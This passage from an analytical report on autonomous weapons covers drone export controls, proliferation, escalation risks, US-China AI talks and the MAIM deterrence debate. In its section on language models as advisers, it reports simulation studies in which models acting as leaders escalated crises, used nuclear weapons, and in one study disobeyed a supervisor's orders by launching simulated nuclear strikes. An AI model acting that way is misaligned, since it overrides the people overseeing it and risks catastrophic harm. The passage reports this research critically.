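| Chip export controls | Not the relevant control | Usually outside for ordinary buyers, but sanctions block sales to Russia |

The United States has loosened its export controls on civilian drones. A January notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can also take off and fly stably in strong gusts. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, raised the threshold for national security controls to three hours. Fox (2026) explains in *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* that the bureau made the change because foreign companies already sell comparable drones, so the old limits did little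 good.

The August rule is stricter in one respect. According to the law firm WSGR, this entry did not previously cover drones that fly out of sight for less than 30 minutes. Exporters must now check that such drones will not go to military users in six countries, including China, Iraq and Venezuela. Drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or radars also stay under the stricter controls, whatever their flight time. But a recognition model can work with an ordinary camera, and the published limits for civilian drones do not cover target recognition.

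Software is even harder to control. SIPRI explains that a model or dataset may need a licence if it is "specially designed or modified" for a listed weapon, or "required" for that weapon to reach its controlled performance. A general-purpose detector usually meets neither test, and material in the public domain is generally exempt. Governments can use "catch-all" rules to control unlisted items, but these mainly cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo. Even if a licence is required, a company can send a model abroad as a file without it passing through customs.

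The Arms Trade Treaty requires its parties to assess whether exported arms could contribute to serious violations of the laws of war or human rights. This assessment could stop a sale of finished drones, but Russia and Iran have not joined the treaty. The best-known American chip controls cover powerful processors for data centres, while a drone needs only a small, cheap processor to recognise vehicles. Sanctions on Russia cover much more, but components recovered from Russian weapons show that restricted parts still get through.

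SIPRI concludes that existing arrangements cover only parts of the problem, and that no binding instrument deals specifically with armed drones. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports updates to the group's control lists, but the group decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so a major new restriction on Russian drones is unlikely.

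### As common as rifles, or confined to capable states?

In 2015 many AI researchers signed an open letter predicting that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Falling hardware prices support the prediction, as does the Molniya, which began in a garage and is now mass-produced. But a rifle lasts for decades and works against any enemy, while an attack drone is used once and its recogniser may need retraining when the enemy changes its camouflage. The world has an estimated 100 million or so Kalashnikov-type rifles. Ukraine expects to make 6 to 7 million small attack drones this year. Even if all of them were autonomous and none were used, it would take about 14 years at the higher rate to make 100 million.

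Others argue that reliable, military-grade systems will stay with capable states because data, testing and integration are difficult. Kronshtadt's failure supports this, as do the detectors whose accuracy fell sharply in unfamiliar scenes. CSIS also concludes that operator training matters more to battlefield results than hardware alone. A group that downloaded a public detector would not have run the trials needed to show that its false positive rate is low.

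A lead in developing reliable autonomous weapons may not last, because a finished model is much easier to copy than to develop. Others could steal the file or get it from an ally, though they would still have to adapt the model to new targets and surroundings. Crude weapons are also easier to develop, since a group that wants to terrorise a market does not need the low false positive rate that an army needs to spare civilians. Crude autonomous weapons could therefore spread widely while reliable ones remained rare, which would be worse for civilians than if both spread at the same pace.

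### What could slow the spread

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives proliferation as one reason to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because armed groups, criminals and terrorists could acquire or misuse them. A ban would not remove software that detects people, which rescue drones also need, but it could reduce the number of tested weapons, specialised datasets and trained engineers available to others. Antipersonnel mines are a partial precedent. The legal trade in them almost disappeared after a 1997 treaty banned them, but armed groups still make their own.

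Better transfer rules could focus on scarce resources such as labelled combat footage, which is more promising than trying to restrict every small drone. SIPRI suggests that states specify which military uses of AI should trigger controls, possibly including fully autonomous weapons, and explain when a model counts as "specially designed". They could also extend controls on military users to more high-risk destinations. Many arms makers collect and label their own data, so officials can more easily show that a dataset has a military purpose. Foreign competition is also a weaker objection to controlling this data, because few suppliers can offer thousands of hours of labelled combat footage. Enforcement would still depend on audits and digital forensics, and rules that covered general-purpose models would seriously disrupt civilian work.

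Governments could require manufacturers to check buyers, keep sales records and report suspicious orders. The August rule already makes American drone exporters check some buyers. Such requirements work best against large customers. If each of the 2,200 Molniyas launched in September 2025 had carried one AI computer, Russia would have needed more than 26,000 computers a year at that rate. Orders on that scale are hard to hide completely, even when they pass through several intermediaries, but an armed group that needs ten computers can buy them without any manufacturer noticing.

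Safeguards in civilian drones, such as software that blocks flights over airports or prisons, can stop careless users and some criminals. They do little against someone who builds an airframe from scratch or can replace the software. Manufacturers can also remove them. In January 2025 DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, replaced most of its automatic flight blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. BISI thinks the economic interests involved make government bans on commercial drones unlikely.

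## How autonomous weapons could start or widen a war

As more states acquire autonomous weapons, rivals will more often operate them within range of each other. This could cause inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict widens without either side's leaders intending it. No war is known to have started this way, so the concern rests mostly on older accidents, wargames and reasoning about incentives. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Four possible routes to escalation are a mistaken attack, a spiral of reactions between opposing machines, a greater willingness to use force, and a threat to an enemy's nuclear weapons.

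### A mistaken engagement

Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait, one of them with armed drones. A drone mistakes the other navy's patrol boat for an attacker and sinks it. The government that lost the boat can't tell whether the sinking was a recognition error or was ordered, so it bombs the base that launched the drone. The bombing kills people, and the government that owns the drone, which may not yet know about the error, believes it is the victim of an unprovoked attack.

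Even a very reliable weapon could make such a mistake if it meets enough other craft. Assume that the chance of a wrongful engagement is 1 in 100,000 per encounter, with 200 encounters a day for 90 days. That makes 18,000 encounters, and if errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 16%

The numbers are invented, but the assumed error rate would be hard to verify. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system meets it.

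The result changes a good deal if errors share a cause, such as a new paint scheme that every copy of a model misreads.

| Assumption | Expected wrongful engagements in 90 days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.18 | 16% |
| Same average rate, but errors come in batches of ten | 0.18 | 2% |
| Independent errors, but the error rate is 1% in the one encounter in 100 that involves unfamiliar conditions | 2 | 86% |
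| Independent errors, with 20 encounters a day | 0.018 | 2% |

In the second row, correlation makes it less likely that anything goes wrong. But if something does, the drones sink ten boats, perhaps in one afternoon, and few governments would believe it was an accident. The third row shows the effect of distribution shift. The drones still perform as tested in 99% of encounters, but the remaining 180 encounters account for nearly all the danger.

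The main counterargument is that governments often tolerate terrible mistakes. In July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and within weeks Iran agreed to a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. In January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176, and no war followed. If one wrongful engagement in 20 led to serious fighting, the risk over the 90 days in the first row would be about 0.9%.

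These cases are only partly reassuring, because people made both mistakes and investigators could question those people. A government that blames its software may find it harder to convince a rival that an attack was a mistake, since it could use the same excuse after a deliberate one. Good records could help, but the government would have to show the rival how its weapon chooses targets.

### Systems that react to each other

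Automated systems can escalate against each other even if each one works as designed. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used software to price the same biology book. One program set its price slightly below the other seller's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first seller's. Each round therefore raised both prices by roughly 27%, and the book's price passed $23 million before anyone intervened. Testing either program alone would not have revealed the problem.

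In the military version, drones might move closer when a radar tracks them, while an air-defence system tracks anything that moves closer. Each reaction would trigger the next until a drone came near enough for the air defence to fire. If each reaction took two seconds, a supervisor who needed 32 seconds to notice, judge and stop an attack, as in the earlier lorry example, would intervene after 16 reactions. Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's first autonomous weapons policy, calls the danger a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour.

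*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes the best-known experiment on this subject, which is now mainly of historical interest. It was a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides used AI and autonomous systems widely. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had, using the surrender of human control as a threat. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

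A single wargame can show that a sequence of events is conceivable, but not how likely it is. The players had to imagine how future machines would behave, and the game took place before the mass use of drones in Ukraine. Different players might have reached a different outcome from the same scenario.

Physical limits also make it doubtful that a war would spiral like a share price. Drones take time to fly, and they run out of ammunition. Two purely defensive systems can face each other indefinitely without firing, because each fires only at things that approach it. The danger is greatest when mobile weapons from both sides search the same area and treat each other's movements as grounds for attack. Even then, only the weapons that commanders have already activated can fight. They could destroy a great deal in a few minutes, but people would usually have to decide to widen the war further,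 and they might have poor information about what had just happened.

### A lower political cost of using force

Leaders who hesitate to risk a pilot may be quicker to send a drone. Each mission creates another chance of an accident or a clash. Even if the attacker loses no one, the state under attack may retaliate for its own dead by striking a ship or base with people in it.

Low risk to one's own forces can also weaken legal restraints. In 2011, the Obama administration argued that American operations in Libya, which included drone strikes, were not "hostilities" under the law that limits wars without congressional approval. One of its reasons was that American forces faced little danger. Remotely piloted aircraft and cruise missiles already have this effect, and autonomy could increase it. If every drone no longer needed a pilot, a government could start a much larger campaign without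 sending or training many people.

But losing an uncrewed system may provoke less retaliation than losing a crew. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran versions of the same crisis with national security professionals, changing whether the aircraft had a crew. Players were more willing to send drones on risky missions, but they escalated less after an enemy shot one down. Survey experiments in his later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), also suggest weaker demand for retaliation when a drone is lost.

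The experiments isolate the effect of the crew, which real crises rarely allow. But the participants faced no voters, grieving families or hostile press, and the aircraft were remotely piloted. People may also react differently when their spy drone is shot down than when their autonomous weapon has just killed people.

Real events broadly support the finding. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying it might kill 150 people and would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023, a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the United States did not retaliate with force.

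Restraint after losing a drone can encourage attacks, because an enemy who expects no retaliation has less reason to leave drones alone. RAND's researchers also concluded that crewed systems may be better at deterring an attack. Drones could therefore produce more clashes, each less dangerous than one between crewed aircraft. The total danger would rise if the increase in clashes outweighed the lower danger of each one, but neither the experiments nor the few real cases can show whether it would.

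### Threats to nuclear forces

Nuclear-armed states hide some of their weapons on submarines or mobile launchers so that they can retaliate after a surprise attack. If a rival deployed thousands of autonomous drones that could search for and destroy those weapons, the owner might fear losing them all. It could respond by scattering its launchers, letting lower-ranking officers fire them, or planning to launch as soon as it detected an attack. Each response makes an accidental or mistaken nuclear launch more likely. The owner might respond this way even if the rival planned no attack and its drones worked poorly, as long as the owner believed the drones might work well.

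Cheap drones have already hit nuclear-capable forces. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries deep inside Russia and destroyed or damaged aircraft at several air bases, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Pilots controlled the drones remotely, although Ukrainian officials said software could take over if the signal failed. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but the attack did not threaten its ability to retaliate, because its missiles and submarines were intact.

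Destroying an entire nuclear force is much harder than destroying part of it. Suppose a swarm has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each mobile launcher, independently of the others. Against 50 launchers, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and on average two or three survive. A single surviving launcher could destroy a city, so few sane leaders would take that risk. Against only ten launchers, the chance of destroying all of them rises to about 60%. States with small arsenals therefore have more reason to worry about such an attack than Russia or the United States.

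In practice, 95% would be extraordinarily good. Launchers look much like other large lorries, which vastly outnumber them, and decoys are cheap. Submarines are even harder to find because water blocks radio and light over long distances, and a small underwater drone can't keep pace with a nuclear submarine for long. Defenders can also use autonomous drones to guard launchers or detect intruders. The technical threat to large arsenals still looks remote, but a government under pressure may assume the worst case.

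### The Petrov false alarm and nuclear command

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

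Petrov used knowledge that was not in the satellite data, but he later put the odds of a real attack at about even, so luck also played a part. Another officer might have trusted the computer, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. Petrov also could not have launched anything himself, and his report would have gone up a chain of people who could still have doubted it.

Later promises of human control cover different parts of that chain. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Russia is not known to have made a comparable commitment.

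The American-Chinese statement is valuable because both governments published it, but it is not binding, and it does not define control or provide a way to check compliance. It also covers only the final decision. The Soviet Union could have satisfied it in 1983, when people held the power to launch and a computer supplied the false warning. The three Western governments' wording is broader because it also covers what informs the decision, which clearly includes a missile warning. Even so, a leader with ten minutes to act on a warning that a computer rates as highly reliable is in much the same position as an officer with 20 seconds to approve a target.

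### Language models as advisers

Several recent simulations examined whether language models acting as advisers or leaders escalate crises. They did not test the recognition models that select targets in weapons, which are not used to decide whether to invade or negotiate.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models. In each simulation, copies of one model played the leaders of eight fictional countries for 14 turns, and another model described the consequences of their actions. The leaders could negotiate, trade, build up their forces, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five models showed statistically significant escalation early in the games, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions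 were rare, though most models produced some.

A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which Fujimoto and Benz also describe, reported similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Better reasoning did not remove the problem, and some models disobeyed a supervisor's orders by carrying out simulated nuclear strikes.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when time was running out.

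Nuclear use was far more common in Payne's games than in those of Rivera and colleagues, which suggests that the rules, the scenario and the choice of models strongly affect the result. Payne's scenarios began with two nuclear powers already in a crisis. A model may also treat such a game as fiction, in which using a nuclear weapon has no real consequences. These figures do not predict what a model would recommend to a real government, let alone what the government would do. The studies still give good reason to test a model under time pressure before a military staff relies on its advice.

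### Hotlines and rules for encounters

Fujimoto and Benz distinguish arms control, which sets agreed limits, from confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. They suggest it may be too early for arms control of military AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. Rivals can agree on confidence-building measures without first deciding which weapons to ban.

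Hotlines help after an incident. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A call could stop retaliation for a sunken patrol boat, but it would come too late to interrupt two swarms that react within seconds. The caller also needs to know what happened, and finding out what an autonomous weapon did may take hours of examining data. A government can also, without any international agreement, program its weapons to stop after a first engagement and wait for human instructions.

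Rules for encounters between military forces can prevent incidents. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships and aircraft would keep a safe distance from each other and avoid simulated attacks. The 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which the American and Chinese navies both adopted, advises captains to talk by radio and avoid aiming weapons at other ships. An uncrewed vessel could keep a safe distance more reliably than an angry captain, but answering an unexpected radio message would be harder for it. In 2021, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, along with marking the systems and limiting where they operate.

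A marked vessel would show a light or send a signal when operating autonomously, so that others would know to keep away and not to expect a human reply. But the signal would also help an enemy find the vessel, and software can change the vessel's mode without any visible sign. States would probably accept marking on peacetime patrols and abandon it once fighting began.

Geographic limits are more promising. Two states could keep autonomous weapons out of a disputed strait or away from each other's missile submarine bases. In the example above, cutting encounters from 200 to 20 a day lowers the chance of a wrongful engagement from 16% to about 2%, even if the software doesn't improve. Each side can also see when a vessel enters a forbidden area, although it may not know whether the vessel is autonomous. But rivals most want to patrol the places where a limit would help most.

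### The American-Chinese channels

The United States and China now have two efforts to improve communication, one about AI and one between their armed forces. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from the two sides, except that the White House uses "super intelligence" or SI, President Trump's preferred term, where Beijing uses "AI".

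The U.S.-China AI channel does not seem designed for weapons. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects it to carry warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models. The public statements do not establish who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations. A warning that a drone had sunk a boat would need to reach naval commanders, and trade officials are an unusual route to them.

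In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent also says he expects the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. That could be useful, but Trump has set limits on openness; Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I'm not looking to open it up." To send a useful alert, a government would have to admit a failure to its main rival, probably before fully understanding it.

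The military talks address the problem more directly. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reported in September that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". A working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. Beijing suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they have made little use of it since. A channel that one side closes in protest may be unavailable in a crisis.

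Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but he described the agreement in different ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

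The first version might rule out a drone that searches a road for lorries and attacks them without further human approval. The narrower versions would allow it, because attacking one lorry would hardly count as a major military action and a person ordered the operation. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". The narrower versions would not require the United States to change Directive 3000.09.

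It is also unclear how far China shares Bessent's account. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. In the Chinese account, relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That is a general aim for AI and places no specific duty on armed forces. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is a narrower but firmer commitment, because both governments put it in writing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing there.

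## The comparison with nuclear weapons and its limits

Politicians, researchers and campaigners often compare AI with nuclear weapons, but they mean different things. Some mean that autonomous weapons are a new class of weapon, as momentous as the atomic bomb. Others have in mind the most advanced AI models, which they see as a strategic asset that rival states must deter each other from developing. Arms control specialists look to nuclear treaties as a model for agreements on AI. A drone that recognises lorries has little in common with a data centre that trains the world's most capable model, so an argument about one often doesn't hold for the other.

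### Autonomous weapons as a new class of weapon

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) repeated a description of autonomous weapons as "the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms", and also predicted that they would become the new Kalashnikovs. In April 2024, Austria hosted a conference in Vienna with officials from 144 countries. The Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, told the conference, "This is the Oppenheimer moment of our generation" (Klare, 2024, *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*). Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later argued for international control of atomic energy.

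Schallenberg's point was mainly about timing, since he added that the opportunity for prevention was closing. The comparison is reasonable in that respect. The 2015 letter mentions nuclear weapons partly for contrast, noting that autonomous weapons "require no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials", so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. This is a good reason to worry about them, but it also weakens the comparison, because the difficulty of making fissile material is a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons.

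| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons with learned targeting | Most advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | No scarce materials, though good training data is hard to get | Huge numbers of advanced chips, and the power to run them |
| Visible facilities | Reactors and enrichment plants, which are hard to hide for long | Few; a workshop can assemble small drones | Large data centres, whose activity is hard to see from outside |
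| Damage per weapon | Up to a whole city | Usually a vehicle or a few people | No fixed amount |
| Clear line between use and non-use | Yes, because nobody can mistake a nuclear explosion | No, because a strike looks the same if a pilot chose the target | No, because people use the models all the time |
| Deterrence by retaliation | Strong if enough weapons survive a first strike | Weak | Disputed |
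| Civilian uses | Reactors and medicine, but hardly any for a warhead | Many for the parts and software | Most uses are civilian |
| Number of producers | Nine states | Many states and companies | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Taboo | No use in war since 1945 | Unease about machines that kill people, but long acceptance of missile defences | None against development |

The comparison is weakest on the damage the weapons do and on the line between use and non-use. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that states have refrained from using nuclear weapons partly because "none" is a simple limit. Any other limit, such as "only small ones" or "only at sea", leads to arguments about further exceptions. "None" is no longer possible as a limit for autonomous weapons, because navies installed automatic guns against missiles decades ago. A taboo could still form around a narrower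 kind of use, such as seeking out and attacking people, but outsiders would often be unable to tell whether anyone had broken it.

Retaliation is also a poor deterrent against drone attacks. Russia and Ukraine have launched drones at each other throughout their war, even though each could expect the other to respond in kind. Nuclear retaliation deters because the damage to the attacker would far outweigh anything it could gain from war.

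The most advanced AI models resemble nuclear weapons in needing scarce inputs and visible facilities, so a government could try to control them by counting chips and looking for data centres. That approach would do very little to control target-recognition software that runs on a computer costing a few hundred dollars.

### Whether swarms are weapons of mass destruction

One small drone can't do much damage, but an attacker could launch thousands. Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst, argued in a study for the US Air Force that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction. In Modern War Institute's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, he defines such a swarm as several drones that move by themselves, choose their own targets and work together towards shared objectives. He argues that an attacker can exceed any casualty threshold for mass destruction by adding more drones.

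This argument depends on autonomy, because without it an attacker who wanted to use 10,000 drones at once would need thousands of pilots and as many radio links.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows the argument's limits. Suppose each drone costs $1,000 and has a 50% chance of killing one person, and a lorry can carry 100 drones. To kill 1,000 people, an attacker would need 2,000 drones, which would cost $2 million and fit into 20 lorries. The 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed a comparable number, over 1,400 by the American count. To kill 100,000 people, roughly the toll of the Hiroshima bomb, the attacker would need 200,000 drones and 2,000 lorries. Ukraine's output of small attack drones shows that production would not be the obstacle. But it would be very hard to move 2,000 lorries into position unnoticed, and people would go indoors once the attack began.

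Swarms could plausibly match chemical weapons but would hardly match a large nuclear weapon. Kallenborn takes a similar view. He compares swarms with chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and perhaps low-yield nuclear weapons, but concedes that they are unlikely to do as much harm as most major nuclear weapons. He also thinks they would be a poor strategic deterrent. One likely reason is that walls, nets, jamming and bad weather would make their effect uncertain, while a nuclear-armed state can be fairly sure what a warhead will do to a city.

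In the recorded talk *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, Kallenborn adds that such swarms cannot effectively tell civilian from military targets. This claim is too sweeping if it covers every swarm, because drones that search for warships on the open sea have an easier task, but it is more convincing for swarms that hunt people in towns. Choussat (2026) argues that an attacker who wants to kill civilians indiscriminately needs much less autonomy than an army that wants to destroy hardened targets, because the drones only have to navigate buildings, find people and follow them. Choussat believes few obstacles to such weapons remain, though nobody has yet documented a mass killing by an autonomous swarm.

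The label "weapon of mass destruction" might have less legal effect than it suggests. In 1948, a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, along with future weapons of comparable destructive effect. A large anti-personnel swarm could fall into the last category. But the treaties that use the general term, such as the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, mainly forbid states to station such weapons in certain places. Kallenborn therefore also calls for new non-proliferation treaties.

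Negotiators would also have to decide how many drones make a weapon of mass destruction. An army could keep 2,000 drones for use against tanks and later load software that targets people. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not need such a threshold, because it would apply even to a single drone.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known attempt to apply nuclear deterrence to AI concerns superintelligence and does not directly address learned targeting. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and it does not yet exist. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if a state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that fear of sabotage can deter states from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction",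 or MAIM.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAD, states threaten to punish an attack after it happens, while under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

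*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to show why retaliation is so important in the nuclear case. Suppose a state gains *V* if a first strike destroys all of its rival's nuclear weapons, which happens with probability *π*. If the strike fails, retaliation costs the attacker *D*, and attacking costs *I* in any case. The attack is worthwhile only if

*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* > 0, or *V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*

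Take *D* as 100 and *I* as 1, in arbitrary units. A strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile only if the attacker expects to gain more than about 12 from success. If submarines and mobile launchers cut that chance to 10%, the gain must exceed 910. Weapons that survive an attack therefore make waiting safe. In a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the ablest people at most mental work, the paper assumes that the winner dominates everything and the loser cannot retaliate. Under that assumption, waiting is dangerous, so both sides hurry.

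MAIM also starts from that assumption of total dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access to superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone else and might even make its rivals' nuclear forces useless. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could get so far ahead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could be decisive once AI systems do all the research on their successors, a process they call "intelligence recursion". Nobody has evidence that could settle the dispute, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both the fear that AI could find hidden nuclear weapons and James Fearon's argument that even superintelligence would struggle against countermeasures.

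MAIM also assumes that governments will recognise the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same authors, objects that the threat works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence services routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks, and that analysts in Washington and probably Beijing understand the stakes. This is convincing about spying but less so about sabotage, because a president asked to approve an attack on a nuclear power's data centre would need to believe that the danger was real.

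#### Seeing a project in time

A government that takes the threat seriously still has to detect it. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much to better algorithms and needed less infrastructure than its American rivals. Progress may also come in bursts and at many laboratories at once. The spies who monitor a rival's work could also steal it, which would speed up the race.

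Arnold describes two possible errors. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a push towards superintelligence and sabotage it. Or it might miss a powerful new design altogether. Detecting nuclear weapons was easier. In *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman describes how aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive particles after the first Soviet test in 1949. Even then, some senior American officials at first refused to believe that the test had happened. Rehman does not expect a comparable way to detect superintelligence.

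Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal would add inspections and regular talks. Governments would indeed lack good information either way, but one committed to sabotaging dangerous projects is more likely to attack because of an intelligence error.

#### Deciding where the line is

Hendrycks has suggested thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research as the threshold for sabotage. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that this may be too late, because the step from automated research to a decisive advantage could be very short. A state could also approach the threshold so gradually that no single step would justify a response. Using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections is also circular, since a state needs something like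 inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would set the threshold earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. The example is only partly helpful, because a power grid failure is obvious to everyone, while a rise in AI's share of research from 60% to 70% has no visible effect.

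#### Sabotage and escalation

The plan also depends on sabotage working. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers can restore a saved copy of a model after an attack. In the simulation exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects but never stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, that the supply of the best chips is fragile, and that the threat is useful even if it only slows a rival. The last point concedes a good deal, because the race would continue.

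If covert sabotage fails, the next steps are open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that Rehman and two RAND colleagues call such threats "unilateral and coercive". The critics also argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it has little reason to give in. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, and that small, well-signalled steps give both sides chances to stop.

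Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. But they cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a counterexample, because the United States risked nuclear war then to prevent a shift in the balance of power. Each side's uncertainty about which case applies could be dangerous in itself.

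RAND researchers draw a different lesson from the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want states to make their AI industries resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. Under MAIM, however, states would avoid protecting their projects too well. Each side can claim support from nuclear history, because stability under MAD depended on protecting weapons while leaving cities vulnerable, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty deliberately limited missile defences. The two sides disagree partly about whether data centres should be protected like missile submarines or left exposed like cities.

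#### What follows for targeting

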